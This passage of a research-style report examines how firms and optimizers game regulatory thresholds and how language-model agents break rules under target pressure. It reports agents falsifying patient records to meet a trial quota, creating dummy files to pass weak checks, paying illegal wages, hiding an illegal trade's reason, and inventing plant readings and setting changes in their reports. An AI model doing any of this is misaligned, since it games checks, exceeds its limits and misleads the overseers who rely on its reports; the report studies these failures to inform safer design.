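Both sanctions keep the same farms at exactly 180 kg. This is called bunching, an unusual concentration of cases on the favourable side of a threshold. With the fixed fine, no farm spreads between 180 and 205 kg, because a farm that is going to pay the fine anyway has no reason to use less than its full rate. The per-kilogram penalty leaves no such gap, and every farm over the cap uses less than it would have without the penalty.

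A developer monitoring a planner with a fixed penalty can't rely on small breaches as an early warning. If the penalty is €30 a hectare, the planner keeps to the 180 kg limit while wheat sells at €0.20, because a breach would gain only €24. When wheat rises to €0.30, the gain becomes €58 and the planner goes straight to 229 kg.

### Staying below a size threshold

Some thresholds are legal to exceed, but doing so brings stricter regulation. Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant that could emit 100 tons or more of a pollutant a year is normally a "major source". It faces tighter standards and more frequent permit renewals, and in areas with poor air quality it has to buy offsets for its pollution. The threshold is 25 tons in the most polluted areas and 10 tons in California's South Coast district.

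Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, collected permit data on 46,348 facilities in nine states and found substantial bunching just below the thresholds. Enforcement activity was about half a standard deviation greater for major sources, so plants had a good reason to avoid the label. Their model combines a fixed cost of being a major source with a higher cost per ton, so costs jump at the threshold and rise more steeply above it. Fitted to the data, the model predicts that no plant would deliberately choose a figure between 100 and about 124 tons, though random variation blurs this gap in the real distribution.

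The results are preliminary, and bunching in calculated emissions may exaggerate the change in actual pollution. The threshold applies to a plant's potential to emit, which engineers calculate from its design, its pollution controls and any limits on its operating hours. A plant can get below 100 tons by accepting a cap on its hours. Near the threshold, actual emissions were only about a fifth of the potential. Staying just below the threshold is also lawful, provided the engineers calculate the potential honestly.

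The incentive recently grew for some plants. Since January 2, 2026, major sources of hazardous air pollutants have again been able to reclassify themselves and follow less stringent standards, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification* (2026).

A threshold doesn't always cause bunching, however. From about 2011, Colorado exempted plants emitting less than 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from showing that they met a national air-quality standard. In *Three Essays on Air Pollution Regulation*, Xiao (2023) found no concentration of plants near 40 tons in 2008, 2011, 2014 or 2017, either before or after the change. Xiao also found no sign that the number of smaller emitters grew or that they polluted more.

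The test had limited power because three quarters of the state's emitters reported less than about 6.4 tons, far from the threshold. The exemption may also have mattered little to emitters near the threshold, since it removed only one step of the permit process. An optimizer has reason to move to the favourable side of a threshold only if it gains more than it gives up by moving.

### Moving harm out of the measurement

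Many American air monitors measure fine particles only every sixth day, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2018) used satellite observations to compare the days with and without monitoring. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county had come close to the legal standard in the previous month, and there was no gap where air quality had recently been good. The gap also disappeared when a monitor was retired, and Zou found none around monitors that operate daily.

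Companies may not have caused all of this difference, since local governments were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue air-quality warnings asking people to drive less. Either way, the air was cleaner on the one day in six that was monitored, so the official average understated pollution.

Coal plants respond to wind direction as well as to the calendar. *Go with the Wind* (Sun, 2025) compared daily emissions from US coal plants with wind direction, measured on a scale from −1, when the wind blows straight from the plant to its nearest monitor, to 1, when it blows the opposite way. An increase of one standard deviation on this scale raised sulphur dioxide emissions by 0.8% (about 78 kg) and nitrogen oxide emissions by 0.4% (about 24 kg).

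The plants burned no more fuel on those days, but they emitted more pollution per unit of fuel. This suggests that they turned down their cleaning equipment, which is expensive to run. The effect was stronger in counties that had failed the air-quality standard. Sun found no significant effect at gas plants, or at plants whose nearest monitor was in another state, whose regulators have no authority over them. Although the percentages are small, this combination is hard to explain by chance or by the weather itself.

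Each plant's own stack monitors recorded the extra pollution and sent the figures to the government, which is how Sun could detect it. But a county's legal status depends on the outdoor monitors, so the plants had a particular reason to keep those readings low.

Companies in China have used rain in a similar way. Regulators there rely largely on river stations that raise an alarm when pollution concentrations exceed a limit. Zhao and Yuan (2026), in *Pollution in the Rain*, studied 147 stations from 2014 to 2019. After heavy rain, organic pollution fell where there was little industry upstream, as expected from dilution, but rose where there were many polluting firms. They conclude that firms store untreated wastewater on dry days and release it when it rains. They estimate the discharges at about 75,000 tons a year, equal to 43% of the national target for reducing such pollution from industry.

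The river data can't identify individual offenders, but Zhao and Yuan tested other explanations, including runoff from farms and homes, and rejected them.

An optimizer could arrive at this plan without any concept of evasion. Suppose its only limit is 20 mg of pollution per litre at the river station. When the river flows at 10 cubic metres a second, the limit allows 200 grams a second. When rain triples the flow, it allows 600. If the optimizer controls a storage tank and pays for every litre it treats, holding the wastewater back until it rains is simply the cheapest feasible plan. An enforced limit on the river reading would permit that plan, and so would a penalty on the same reading. (Moving pollution from air to water raises a further problem, because each may have its own limit.)

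### Distorting the measurement

Private garages in New York tested the emissions of older cars. *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* (Pierce and Snyder, 2012) found a sharp drop in the number of results just above the failing threshold. On April 1, 2003, the state tightened the limits for two pollutants. More than half of the cars that would have passed under the old limits but failed under the new ones began to pass. The shift appeared within hours, too fast for repairs.

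The procedure made this easy because an inspector could abort the first test twice without reporting it to the state. An inspector who saw that a car was about to fail could stop the test, make a temporary adjustment and start again. Garages also had a reason to help, since customers tend to return to a garage that passed their car. Honest testing would not produce such a pattern, although Pierce and Snyder can't tell which individual tests were fraudulent.

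Automatic monitors are not necessarily better. In July 2014, China lowered its sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal plants from 400 to 200 mg per cubic metre, and to 50 mg in its most polluted and populous regions. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the plants' stack monitors with satellite data. In the regions with the limit of 200 mg, both showed a fall. Where the limit was 50 mg, reported concentrations fell by 51%, but the satellite found no significant change. (The 51% is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to an ordinary fall of about 40%.)

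The satellite and the plants' own readings disagreed where plants had the most to gain from a low reading, but this doesn't prove that the plants cheated. The satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide within 35 km, and only 35 plants were isolated enough for the comparison. Even in the strictest regions, about half of the plants' hourly readings initially exceeded the new limit, so many operators were evidently reporting violations.

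Volkswagen built the distortion into its cars with a "defeat device", software that recognized an emissions test and ran the diesel engine's pollution controls fully only during the test. Engineers wrote that software, but a learned controller could acquire the same behaviour if its training penalized emissions only under test conditions and its inputs showed when a test was in progress. Learned policies can exploit the way a score is calculated, as Baja and colleagues' fertilizer planners did with their efficiency figure.

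### Staying far below the limit

Some firms operate well below the limit. *Enforcement and over-compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) examined monthly reports from 251 American paper mills. On average, the mills discharged 38% of the permitted amount of oxygen-consuming waste and 31% of the permitted suspended solids. About 1% of the mills were in violation in a typical month.

Mills also reduced their discharges further when regulators fined another mill in their state. In the year after the fine, they cut the two pollutants by about 6% and 8%, and even mills far below their limits made cuts. An optimizer that could control its discharges perfectly would have no reason to go further below its limit. But treatment depends on bacteria, temperature and equipment, so discharges fluctuate. About half of the violations for oxygen-consuming waste came from mills whose typical discharge was less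 than half the limit. A mill with unpredictable discharges needs a safety margin between the legal limit and the stricter target it aims for.

The size of the margin depends on how much the output varies. Suppose a plant has a limit of 35 mg per cubic metre, and its operator accepts a 1% chance that a reading exceeds it. If readings vary around the target in a normal, bell-shaped distribution, 1% of them are more than 2.33 standard deviations above it. The target should then be

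35 − 2.33 × standard deviation

A controller with a standard deviation of 3 mg has to aim for 28.0 mg, while one with a standard deviation of 1 mg can aim for 32.7 mg.

| Accepted chance of exceeding 35 mg | Target with a deviation of 3 mg | Target with a deviation of 1 mg |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.1 mg | 33.4 mg |
| 1% | 28.0 mg | 32.7 mg |
| 0.1% | 25.7 mg | 31.9 mg |

At the same 1% risk of violation, the more precise controller emits 17% more on average. Better control software can therefore increase pollution without increasing violations, because it keeps a smaller safety margin below the limit. To keep average emissions at the old level, the regulator has to lower the limit.

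A longer averaging period has the same effect. If the limit applies to the mean of 24 independent hourly readings, a standard deviation of 3 mg shrinks to 0.61 mg, and the target can rise to 33.6 mg. Real readings are rarely independent, since a broken pump affects many hours in a row. A developer who assumes independence, or a bell-shaped distribution without rare large excursions, will set the margin too small.

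The paper mills are thus a poor guide to what a precise optimizer would do. They were cautious partly because their discharges varied randomly, which better control would prevent, and partly because they feared fines, which an optimizer would respond to only if its reward included them. Shimshack and Ward don't try to explain why average discharges were so low in the first place.

### Language-model agents with a target and a rule

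Researchers have begun to test how software behaves when a goal conflicts with a rule, mostly using language-model agents, which choose actions and carry them out through tools such as a command line or a trading system. The developer states the goal and the rule in words, so there is usually no penalty weight, and nothing blocks the agent from breaking the rule.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 such conflicts. Each scenario gives the agent a role, a rule, a multi-step task and a performance target. One version of the instructions demands the result, while the other only makes it desirable. Four language models grade each run for intentional violations. The table gives results for six of the 12 models in the 2026 edition.

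| Model | Violations, all runs | Target desirable | Target demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.8% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

One scenario has a threshold much like those in environmental law. The agent recruits patients for a clinical trial that admits only those with a laboratory value of 10.0 or less. It has to invite at least 50, but only 30 qualify, and another 25 have a value of 10.5. An agent running the model MiniMax M2.7 declared the 25 results to be probable data-entry errors, without any evidence that they were wrong, and overwrote them with values between 5.1 and 7.5.

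Some scenarios also contain deliberately weak checks, such as a program that confirms that a safety log exists without reading it. Some agents created dummy files to pass these checks, choosing their actions by what the enforcement would accept.

Ignorance of the rule explains few of these violations. When Li and colleagues asked each model to judge its own runs afterwards, seven of the 11 models with violations recognized at least 82% of their own violations as unethical. Newer models were not reliably better. The violation rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, but fell from 55.6% to 43.8% between two versions of Gemini Pro. The scenarios were designed to create a conflict, so these rates don't predict how often deployed agents break rules. No person checked the grades, and Claude's perfect score is statistically compatible with failing in up to about 9% of such scenarios.

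Numerical limits appear more directly in EconSafeBench, where agents trade, lend, and set wages and prices under rules that include wage floors, price ceilings and limits on investment size. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on it. Overall violation rates, which include deception, discrimination and misuse of private data, ranged from 8.5% to 40.6%. For explicit rules alone, they ranged from 2.7% for GLM-5 to 54.6% for a small Qwen model.

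All eight models refused every time a user told them outright to exceed an investment limit. But two of them broke the same limit in more than 90% of cases when they had only a target for returns. Testing the models only by asking them to break the rule would not have revealed these violations.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 rounds, making the target harder to meet every ten rounds. An otherwise identical control group kept the original target and never broke the rule. In the investment task, violations rose from 0% in the first ten rounds to an average of 87.5% in the next ten, once no lawful trade could reach the target. In the wage task, the target eventually fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Three models still paid the minimum, but the other five paid illegal wages in 47% to 100% of the final rounds.

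The change looks like the jump that a fixed sanction produces, but the target also rose in steps, so the experiment can't show how the agents would respond to gradual pressure. It does show that a lawful target matters a lot. Similarly, agents in *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, showed no misconduct when they were told simply to maximize income. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) reports that agents under pressure often complete more of their tasks but comply much less.

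In the purchasing tasks of *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents justified their rule violations instead of hiding them. A reviewer who reads the agents' explanations could catch these violations. But in an earlier experiment the paper cites, a trading agent hid the reason for an illegal trade from its manager.

Several agents can also break a shared limit together even when each stays within its own limit. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, gave five customer-service agents authority to issue small credits, with a shared cap of $40 per customer. The combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, including runs with each of the ten models tested. Under stronger performance pressure, the agents paid more and checked the payment history less often. After the researchers repaired the workflow's controls, none of 20 new runs exceeded the cap, though these used only one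 model. A farm-wide nitrogen cap can fail the same way if the planner only checks each field separately.

### What an enforced limit leaves open

An enforced limit prevents straightforward breaches. In EconSafeBench, a trading tool that rejected oversized orders would have prevented every breach of the investment limit, whatever the agent's target. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), a language model supervised a simulated chemical plant, and software checked each proposed action against operating limits. The plant stayed within all its hard constraints, even in scenarios where the ordinary control system shut it down.

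Optimizers still operate at the limit when it is enforced, and enforcement may even encourage this by making it safe. Whether the optimizer can exploit a tolerance depends on the number the developer enforces. If the filter blocks anything above 150 mg, the 30 mg allowance remains available to absorb measurement error. If the developer copies the inspector's test, which includes the allowance, into the filter, the optimizer can use the extra 30 mg.

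An enforced limit doesn't prevent harm outside the quantity it restricts. A cap on the river reading doesn't cover the storage tank, and a filter on monitored days doesn't cover the other five days. Limiting total discharge at the pipe every day would close both loopholes.

Distorted measurements are the most serious gap, because the filter relies on them. In the clinical trial, a screening program enforced a limit by rejecting anyone above 10.0, but the agent got past it by rewriting the records the program read. The agent could have avoided a fixed penalty on the recorded value in the same way.

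An agent can also keep making false reports while every action it takes is permitted. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent that adjusted temperature and humidity settings in a real industrial plant. A safety layer checked each command, and the paper reports that no setting changed except through that layer. The layer refused nine commands for exceeding a limit on cumulative change. In one run, the agent kept requesting changes after reaching that limit, and the researchers stopped it after five consecutive refusals. In another, the agent issued no commands for over three hours but reported five changes of setting and invented readings to confirm four of them. The enforced limits held, but an operator who relied on the agent's reports would have been misled about the plant's state.

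### Remedies and their costs

A safety margin is the simplest remedy for random excesses. For the wheat planner, aiming for 170 kg instead of 180 costs about €14 a hectare. A margin changes the level the optimizer aims for, but it doesn't remove the incentive to distort the measurement or move the harm elsewhere.

More frequent or less predictable inspection addresses gaming over time. Zou estimated that a particle monitor costs about $21,000 a year if it runs every sixth day and $41,000 if it runs daily. Switching about 600 sites to daily monitoring would have added about $12 million a year to the whole network's $48 million cost. Random dates would hide the schedule without requiring more measurements, but staff would have to follow an irregular timetable. Random dates would not prevent gaming based on wind direction, which a plant can observe.

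Temporary crackdowns seem to have little lasting effect. When China's central inspectors arrived for month-long visits, discharges during rain fell sharply, but Zhao and Yuan found that they returned to the old level within a month of the inspectors' departure. Audits influence an optimizer only if someone acts on the results, by correcting the software or by including a large enough expected fine in its reward.

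A charge that begins below the limit gives the optimizer an incentive to keep away from the limit, provided the charge exceeds the shadow price. The earlier charge of €1.50 for each kilogram above 150, which kept the wheat planner to 172 kg, costs the farm about €11 a hectare in lost profit. If the charge is a real tax and not just a term in the reward, the farm also pays about €33 a hectare. A charge also extends the operator's incentive to under-report to every level above 150 kg, because a lower reading reduces the charge.

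Of these remedies, only independent sensors deal directly with distortion. Zhao and Yuan recommend continuous monitoring at each factory's discharge pipe, where rain can't dilute the pollutants. But the Chinese coal plants already had continuous monitors at the stack, so a sensor at the source needs to be checked against a second one that the operator doesn't control. Satellites can provide that check for only some plants, since 16% of those in Karplus and colleagues' data were isolated enough for a satellite reading to be attributed mainly to them.

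Keeping the data independent of the agent can be much easier when the agent is software. The developer of the clinical-trial agent could have given it read-only access to patients' records, and a plant operator can take the settings from the equipment's log instead of the agent's account of what it did.

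## When two limits cannot both be met

Enforced limits restrict an optimizer to lawful actions, so they give it no guidance when every available action would break at least one limit. Such a situation is called infeasible. If all the limits are inviolable, the planning software has no basis for choosing which one to break. It typically reports an error, and what the machine does next depends on how a programmer handled that error. The machine might repeat its last command, brake or switch off.

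Caps rarely conflict, because doing nothing usually satisfies all of them. A plant can shut down, and a farmer can choose not to spread fertilizer. Conflicts normally arise when a rule requires action, such as a duty to keep traffic moving, or when nobody can stop a process. For example, cows produce manure all winter, but Irish farmers may not spread it during a closed period. If the tank fills before spring, the farmer has to find someone to take the manure, or break the law by spreading it or letting the tank overflow.

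### A lorry in the lane

Suppose a lorry stops for ten minutes in front of a driverless car. The opposite lane is clear, but one rule forbids crossing the solid line into it and another forbids obstructing traffic. If the car waits, it obstructs the vehicles behind it for 600 seconds. If it passes the lorry, it crosses the line for 4 seconds and obstructs traffic for 10 seconds.

Penalties always produce a decision. If a second over the line costs *c* and a second of obstruction costs *o*, the car passes when

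4*c* + 10*o* < 600*o*, so *c* < 147.5*o*

The car therefore passes unless the penalty for a second of line-crossing is more than 147.5 times the penalty for a second of obstruction. A developer is unlikely to have chosen the weights with this ratio in mind. A weight only had to exceed the shadow price to hold a single cap, and doubling it changed nothing, but doubling one weight can change the decision when two limits conflict. If *c* is 1,000 and *o* is 100, the car passes when it would otherwise wait more than 50 seconds. Raising *c* to 2,000 increases that threshold to 90 seconds.

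A strict ranking needs no such ratio, but it doesn't account for the length of the wait. If the line rule ranks first, the car waits however long the lorry stays. If the obstruction rule ranks first, the car crosses the line even when the wait would be 11 seconds and crossing saves only one second of obstruction.

The developer could instead declare an exception that lets the car cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle when the road ahead is clear. This works for the lorry, but a fallen tree or a tractor moving at walking pace would need its own exception.

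| Method | Lorry leaves after 11 s | After 60 s | After 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, line-crossing costs 10 times as much | Wait | Pass | Pass |
| Weights, line-crossing costs 100 times as much | Wait | Wait | Pass |
| Line rule ranked first | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Obstruction rule ranked first | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Declared exception for stationary vehicles | May pass | May pass | May pass |
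| Ask a person, who answers after 20 s | Lorry has gone | Person decides | Person decides |

In the table, the length of the lorry's stay is known in advance. In practice the car has to estimate it, and a poor estimate can make the weighted car cross the line just before the lorry drives off.

Stopping to ask a human works if the answer comes quickly. If the operator answers after 20 seconds, the car obstructs traffic for 30 seconds in total instead of 600, and a person has approved the crossing. But the car obstructs traffic as soon as it stops, so asking also breaks a rule. In some places, stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stops halfway past the lorry is in the path of oncoming traffic, and stopping on a railway crossing is even more dangerous. The car therefore has to ask before it reaches a place where it cannot safely stop. If it detects the obstruction from 100 metres away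 while travelling at 10 metres per second, the operator has about ten seconds to answer before the car reaches the lorry.

### Choosing the smallest violation

Developers often use the slack variables described earlier to keep a planner working when no plan meets every limit. The limit "no time over the line" becomes "at most *s* seconds over the line", with a penalty that grows with *s*, so no plan is ruled out entirely. The controller in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* arranges its slack in tiers by rule priority.

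With ordinary slack, the planner may still violate a limit if doing so saves enough fuel or time. To prevent this, it can first find the smallest possible violation and then, among the plans with that violation, look for the one that uses the least fuel or time. The heating planner in the building experiments did this when no setting could keep every room within its comfort band.

However, which violation is smallest depends on how the developer measures violations. In the lorry example, waiting causes 600 seconds of violation and passing causes 14, so a planner that adds up the seconds will pass. But waiting breaks one rule and passing breaks two, so a planner that counts broken rules will wait.

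Under strict priority ordering, also called lexicographic ordering, the planner minimizes the violation of the most important rule, holds it at that minimum, and then does the same for the next rule. It never adds violations of different rules together, and a lower-ranked rule only affects the choice between plans that tie on every higher-ranked rule.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, apply this to a case much like the lorry, with a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane. They rank avoiding a collision first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. Signal temporal logic, a version of the formal language used for shields, measures how far a path breaks each rule. They then sort the violations into levels, with 0 for none:

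| Plan | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass without returning, with the most progress | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The best plan is to pass and return. If the lane rule ranked above progress, staying behind the vehicle would win instead.

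The combined score multiplies the collision, progress and lane levels by 32, 4 and 1 and adds them up. This weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking because each rule has only a few levels. Without levels, no single score can do so in general. The lane violation can't exceed 3, so it can't outweigh one level of progress, which is worth 4. The worst lane and progress scores together come to 27, less than the 32 for a collision. Halder and colleagues build their score on this principle, which lets an ordinary optimizer handle the ranking.

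The levels also prevent tiny differences from deciding the outcome. With exact measurements, a plan that violates the first rule by 3.005 and the second by 100 beats one that violates them by 3.006 and 2, because the second rule matters only when plans tie on the first. Halder and colleagues suggest treating 0.5 and 1 km/h over a speed limit as practically equal, but 10 km/h over as much more serious. In the lorry example, the developer could put all obstructions of up to 30 seconds in one level. The car would then wait 11 seconds instead of crossing the line, even with the obstruction rule ranked first.

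A strict ranking therefore still depends on numbers that someone has to choose. Besides the boundaries between levels, Halder and colleagues' measure has a weight that trades the size of a violation against its duration. If the weight is large, the car will move far out of its lane for a short time rather than stay slightly outside it for longer.

Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks in 2019 to allow some rules to be left unranked against each other. A rulebook might put collisions first but leave the line rule and the obstruction rule unranked. It still excludes a plan that crosses the line for 6 seconds and obstructs traffic for 12, because passing normally is better on both counts. But it doesn't determine whether to wait or pass, so the developer has to add another way to decide. Censi and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage, and leaving the rules unranked also avoids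 implying that their order has been settled.

### Experiments with German traffic rules

An earlier planner ranks 32 rules for a driverless shuttle, covering traffic law, safety, comfort and the timetable. Halder and Althoff (2023), in *Minimum-Violation Velocity Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints*, based the rules partly on German traffic law, but they simplified some and do not claim the rules are legally correct. The planner chooses the shuttle's speed along a fixed path for the next six seconds. It adds up each rule's violation over that time, so a brief violation counts for less than a lasting one.

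Halder and Althoff tested it in three simulated scenarios:

- The shuttle approaches a bus stop too fast to keep a safe distance or pass the bus at the required speed. It brakes hard, which keeps both violations as small as possible.
- Another vehicle cuts in so closely that a crash is unavoidable. The shuttle stops as quickly as it can, although this leaves it standing on a crosswalk. The rule against blocking crossings ranks 24th, while stopping after a crash ranks 2nd.
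- An emergency vehicle comes up behind the shuttle at a red light. The shuttle moves slowly into the junction, because making way ranks 6th and obeying the light ranks 22nd.

In the third scenario, the shuttle would have broken a rule by staying where it was, so a fallback of stopping whenever rules conflict would have blocked the emergency vehicle.

A strict ranking also saves work, because the planner can stop comparing two plans at the first rule on which they differ. Stopping early reduced the number of rule checks considerably but the computing time only slightly, since the skipped rules were mostly quick to check.

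| Scenario | Rule checks, full comparison | Rule checks, stopping early | Time, full comparison | Time, stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus stop | 13,152 | 9,332 | 106 ms | 94 ms |
| Cut-in | 5,376 | 1,978 | 35 ms | 30 ms |
| Emergency vehicle | 18,912 | 11,965 | 90 ms | 78 ms |

The experiments show that the planner follows its ranking and runs fast enough for a prototype. But three chosen scenarios can't establish that the ranking is right in others, and one part of it looks doubtful. The shuttle's own limit on acceleration and braking ranks 17th, above right of way and red lights. If the shuttle could stop for a red light only by braking harder than that limit, it would run the light unless a higher rule prevented it. Halder and Althoff probably didn't intend this, and nobody would notice it without comparing the 32 rules in pairs, of which there are 496.

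Some conflicts are avoidable if the planner looks further ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck just before a no-overtaking sign. A planner that looks only two seconds ahead may react to the sign too late for the car to finish overtaking or drop back.

Huang and colleagues trained a network to predict future violations of three German motorway rules. They added a no-overtaking sign to each of 100 recorded traffic scenes. In the example they show, the ordinary planner began to rate the left lane as risky about 50 metres before the sign, and the trained network about 70 metres before. At 25 metres per second, the extra 20 metres gives the car 0.8 seconds more, which might help if it has nearly passed a truck but not if it has only just drawn alongside.

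They ranked safe distance first, the no-overtaking sign second, and the rule against driving faster than traffic on the left third. But they trained a separate network for each rule and didn't report how often the rules were violated, so the experiment doesn't test the ranking. To use several networks together, a developer would have to weight their predictions, which brings back the problem of choosing the weights.

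### Who may rank legal duties

In these experiments, the researchers chose the rankings themselves. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on a public road a company that ranks the obstruction rule above the line rule has decided which law its cars will break. Legislatures rarely rank their rules, but they have other ways to settle conflicts, and developers should look for these before writing their own ranking.

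A statutory exception settles a conflict in advance. In Britain, for example, the Highway Code, the official guide to road law, lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. The lorry example would therefore often be no conflict there at all. A developer who coded the line as an unconditional ban would have created the conflict by mistake. (Limits that are wrong in themselves are a separate problem.)

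German road traffic regulations put a police officer's signals above all other rules and signs, so an officer can settle a conflict on the spot, although drivers must still take care. A developer can copy this official ranking directly. The car has to recognize the officer and the signal, and it needs another way to resolve conflicts when no officer is present.

Courts consider a defence of necessity after the event. For driving offences, English courts recognize a narrow version called duress of circumstances, which requires a threat of death or serious injury. It might excuse crossing the line to avoid a child, but hardly to avoid a ten-minute wait. A developer therefore can't treat necessity as a general permission to choose the lesser violation.

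Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, try to combine rules set in advance with judgment after the fact. They translate parts of the Highway Code into a restricted form of English that a computer can execute. The Highway Code partly ranks its own rules, since "must" marks legal duties and "should" marks advice that courts may still consider. A separate program, the validator, acts as a police officer or judge. When a camera detects a violation, the validator receives the car's record of what it saw and why it acted, and decides whether to impose a penalty.

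Sartor and Wyner argue that nobody can list every exception in advance, so they let the car add its own justification while driving. In their printed example, any justification creates an exception to the duty to stop at a stop sign. The validator may reject the justification, but only after the car has driven through.

The proof of concept also lets a car break a duty if it has enough penalty points left to cover the violation. If a car with 12 points left incurs a 3-point penalty, its tendency to break rules falls by a quarter. This makes a duty optional for any car that can take the penalty, which is hard to reconcile with the "must" in the Highway Code.

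Judging violations afterwards suits human drivers better than fleets. A driver who crosses a line makes one decision, but a company that programs its cars to do so may repeat that decision thousands of times before a court considers it. For conflicts that recur, regulators should approve the exception or ranking in advance. They could review a ranking much more easily than a ratio of 147.5, although they would also have to check the levels and how the rules interact.

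For rare conflicts, Halder and colleagues propose that a human operator or an automated checker approve plans individually. Their planner first looks for a plan that meets every rule, and a second program may try to repair one that doesn't. The planner looks for the plan with the smallest violation only if both fail, and that plan then needs approval. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that avoids a collision but may break other rules.

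### Waymo's double yellow lines

Waymo has settled a conflict much like the lorry example. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, told the Wall Street Journal that road rules can conflict, as when a delivery truck is stopped. Drivers are not supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic. Human drivers would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too, according to Bindley (2025) in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*.

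The company's reason is that overly passive cars become disruptive. One regular passenger told Bindley about being stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Ludwick said the cars had to be "confidently assertive" for the service to expand in San Francisco.

Bindley's article doesn't specify whether Waymo uses weights, a ranking or a list of exceptions, or how long a car waits before it crosses. It also describes behaviour that a conflict between rules doesn't explain. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after it made a U-turn at a sign forbidding one, and another car changed lanes without signalling. Ludwick declined to discuss specific incidents. A regulator who accepted the exception for delivery trucks would need records that distinguish those crossings from ordinary violations.

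Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers did. This is good evidence about the overall safety of its driving, but it covers only five cities and doesn't measure the safety of the line crossings separately.

### Nitrate in water and nitrous oxide in air

Fertilizer planners face a similar trade-off between two kinds of pollution. Nitrogen can leave a field as nitrate in water or as nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas. Microbes in wet soil convert nitrate into gases that include nitrous oxide, so keeping nitrate in the soil can increase emissions if the soil stays wet.

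In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Agricultural Fertilization and Irrigation Considering N2O Emissions*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained planners to fertilize and irrigate a simulated maize field in Michigan. Every planner's reward rose with yield and fell with the cost of fertilizer and water, but the penalties for pollution differed. The table gives the results per hectare for the 2012 season.

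| Penalty on | Nitrate leached | Nitrous oxide | Nitrogen applied | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate only | 0.0009 kg | 0.314 kg | 140 kg | 11,190 kg |
| Nitrous oxide only | 0.21 kg | 0.223 kg | 140 kg | 10,549 kg |
| Both | 0.175 kg | 0.251 kg | 180 kg | 11,305 kg |

The planner with only the nitrate penalty almost eliminated leaching but emitted 41% more nitrous oxide than the one with only the nitrous oxide penalty. If the law capped leaching at 0.1 kg and nitrous oxide at 0.24 kg, each of these plans would meet one cap, but the compromise plan, made with both penalties, would exceed both. The farmer could probably meet both caps by using less fertilizer, so they would be impossible to meet together only if the farm also had to reach a certain yield.

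The experiment is weak evidence that the penalties caused these differences. The nitrate-only plan would score about 1,307 under the combined reward, more than the 1,272 of the plan trained on that reward. Training therefore missed a better plan, and the missed gain is larger than the whole nitrous oxide penalty of about 25 points. The comparison also covers only one season, and the nitrous oxide model came from field data with only one fertilizer rate.

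The trade-off appeared again when Wang and colleagues raised the temperature by up to 3 °C and simulated 300 seasons for each policy. Planners retrained for the warmer weather leached much less nitrate than the original planner, but emitted about 0.1 kg more nitrous oxide per hectare. The reward penalized both pollutants for both kinds of planner. Wang and colleagues had not expected this result, and attribute it partly to the weights in the reward.

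A planner that enforces only existing nitrogen caps won't account for nitrous oxide unless a separate rule or penalty covers it. Whoever adds one has to decide how much nitrate in a river is as bad as a kilogram of nitrous oxide. That judgment is as much political as scientific, and a software developer has no special authority to make it.

### Failing the task

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* would require the company's AI models to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that Microsoft published the draft on September 14, 2026, and asked for feedback. THE Journal reported that month that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and that a revised version would guide development from 2027.

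There is a good case for this approach with language-model agents. In the wage experiments, most of the models paid illegal wages once no lawful action could reach the target. An agent that failed instead would have shown its operator that the target could not be reached lawfully. It also wouldn't need to judge when a rule deserves an exception. The agent in the clinical-trial scenario misjudged this when it rewrote patients' records.

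Hard limits can leave work unfinished, including work that a sensible person would have completed. If an outdated rule blocks 20 of a purchasing agent's 1,000 weekly orders, people have to handle those 20 or go without the goods. This is usually acceptable for office supplies but could be serious for a hospital's medicines.

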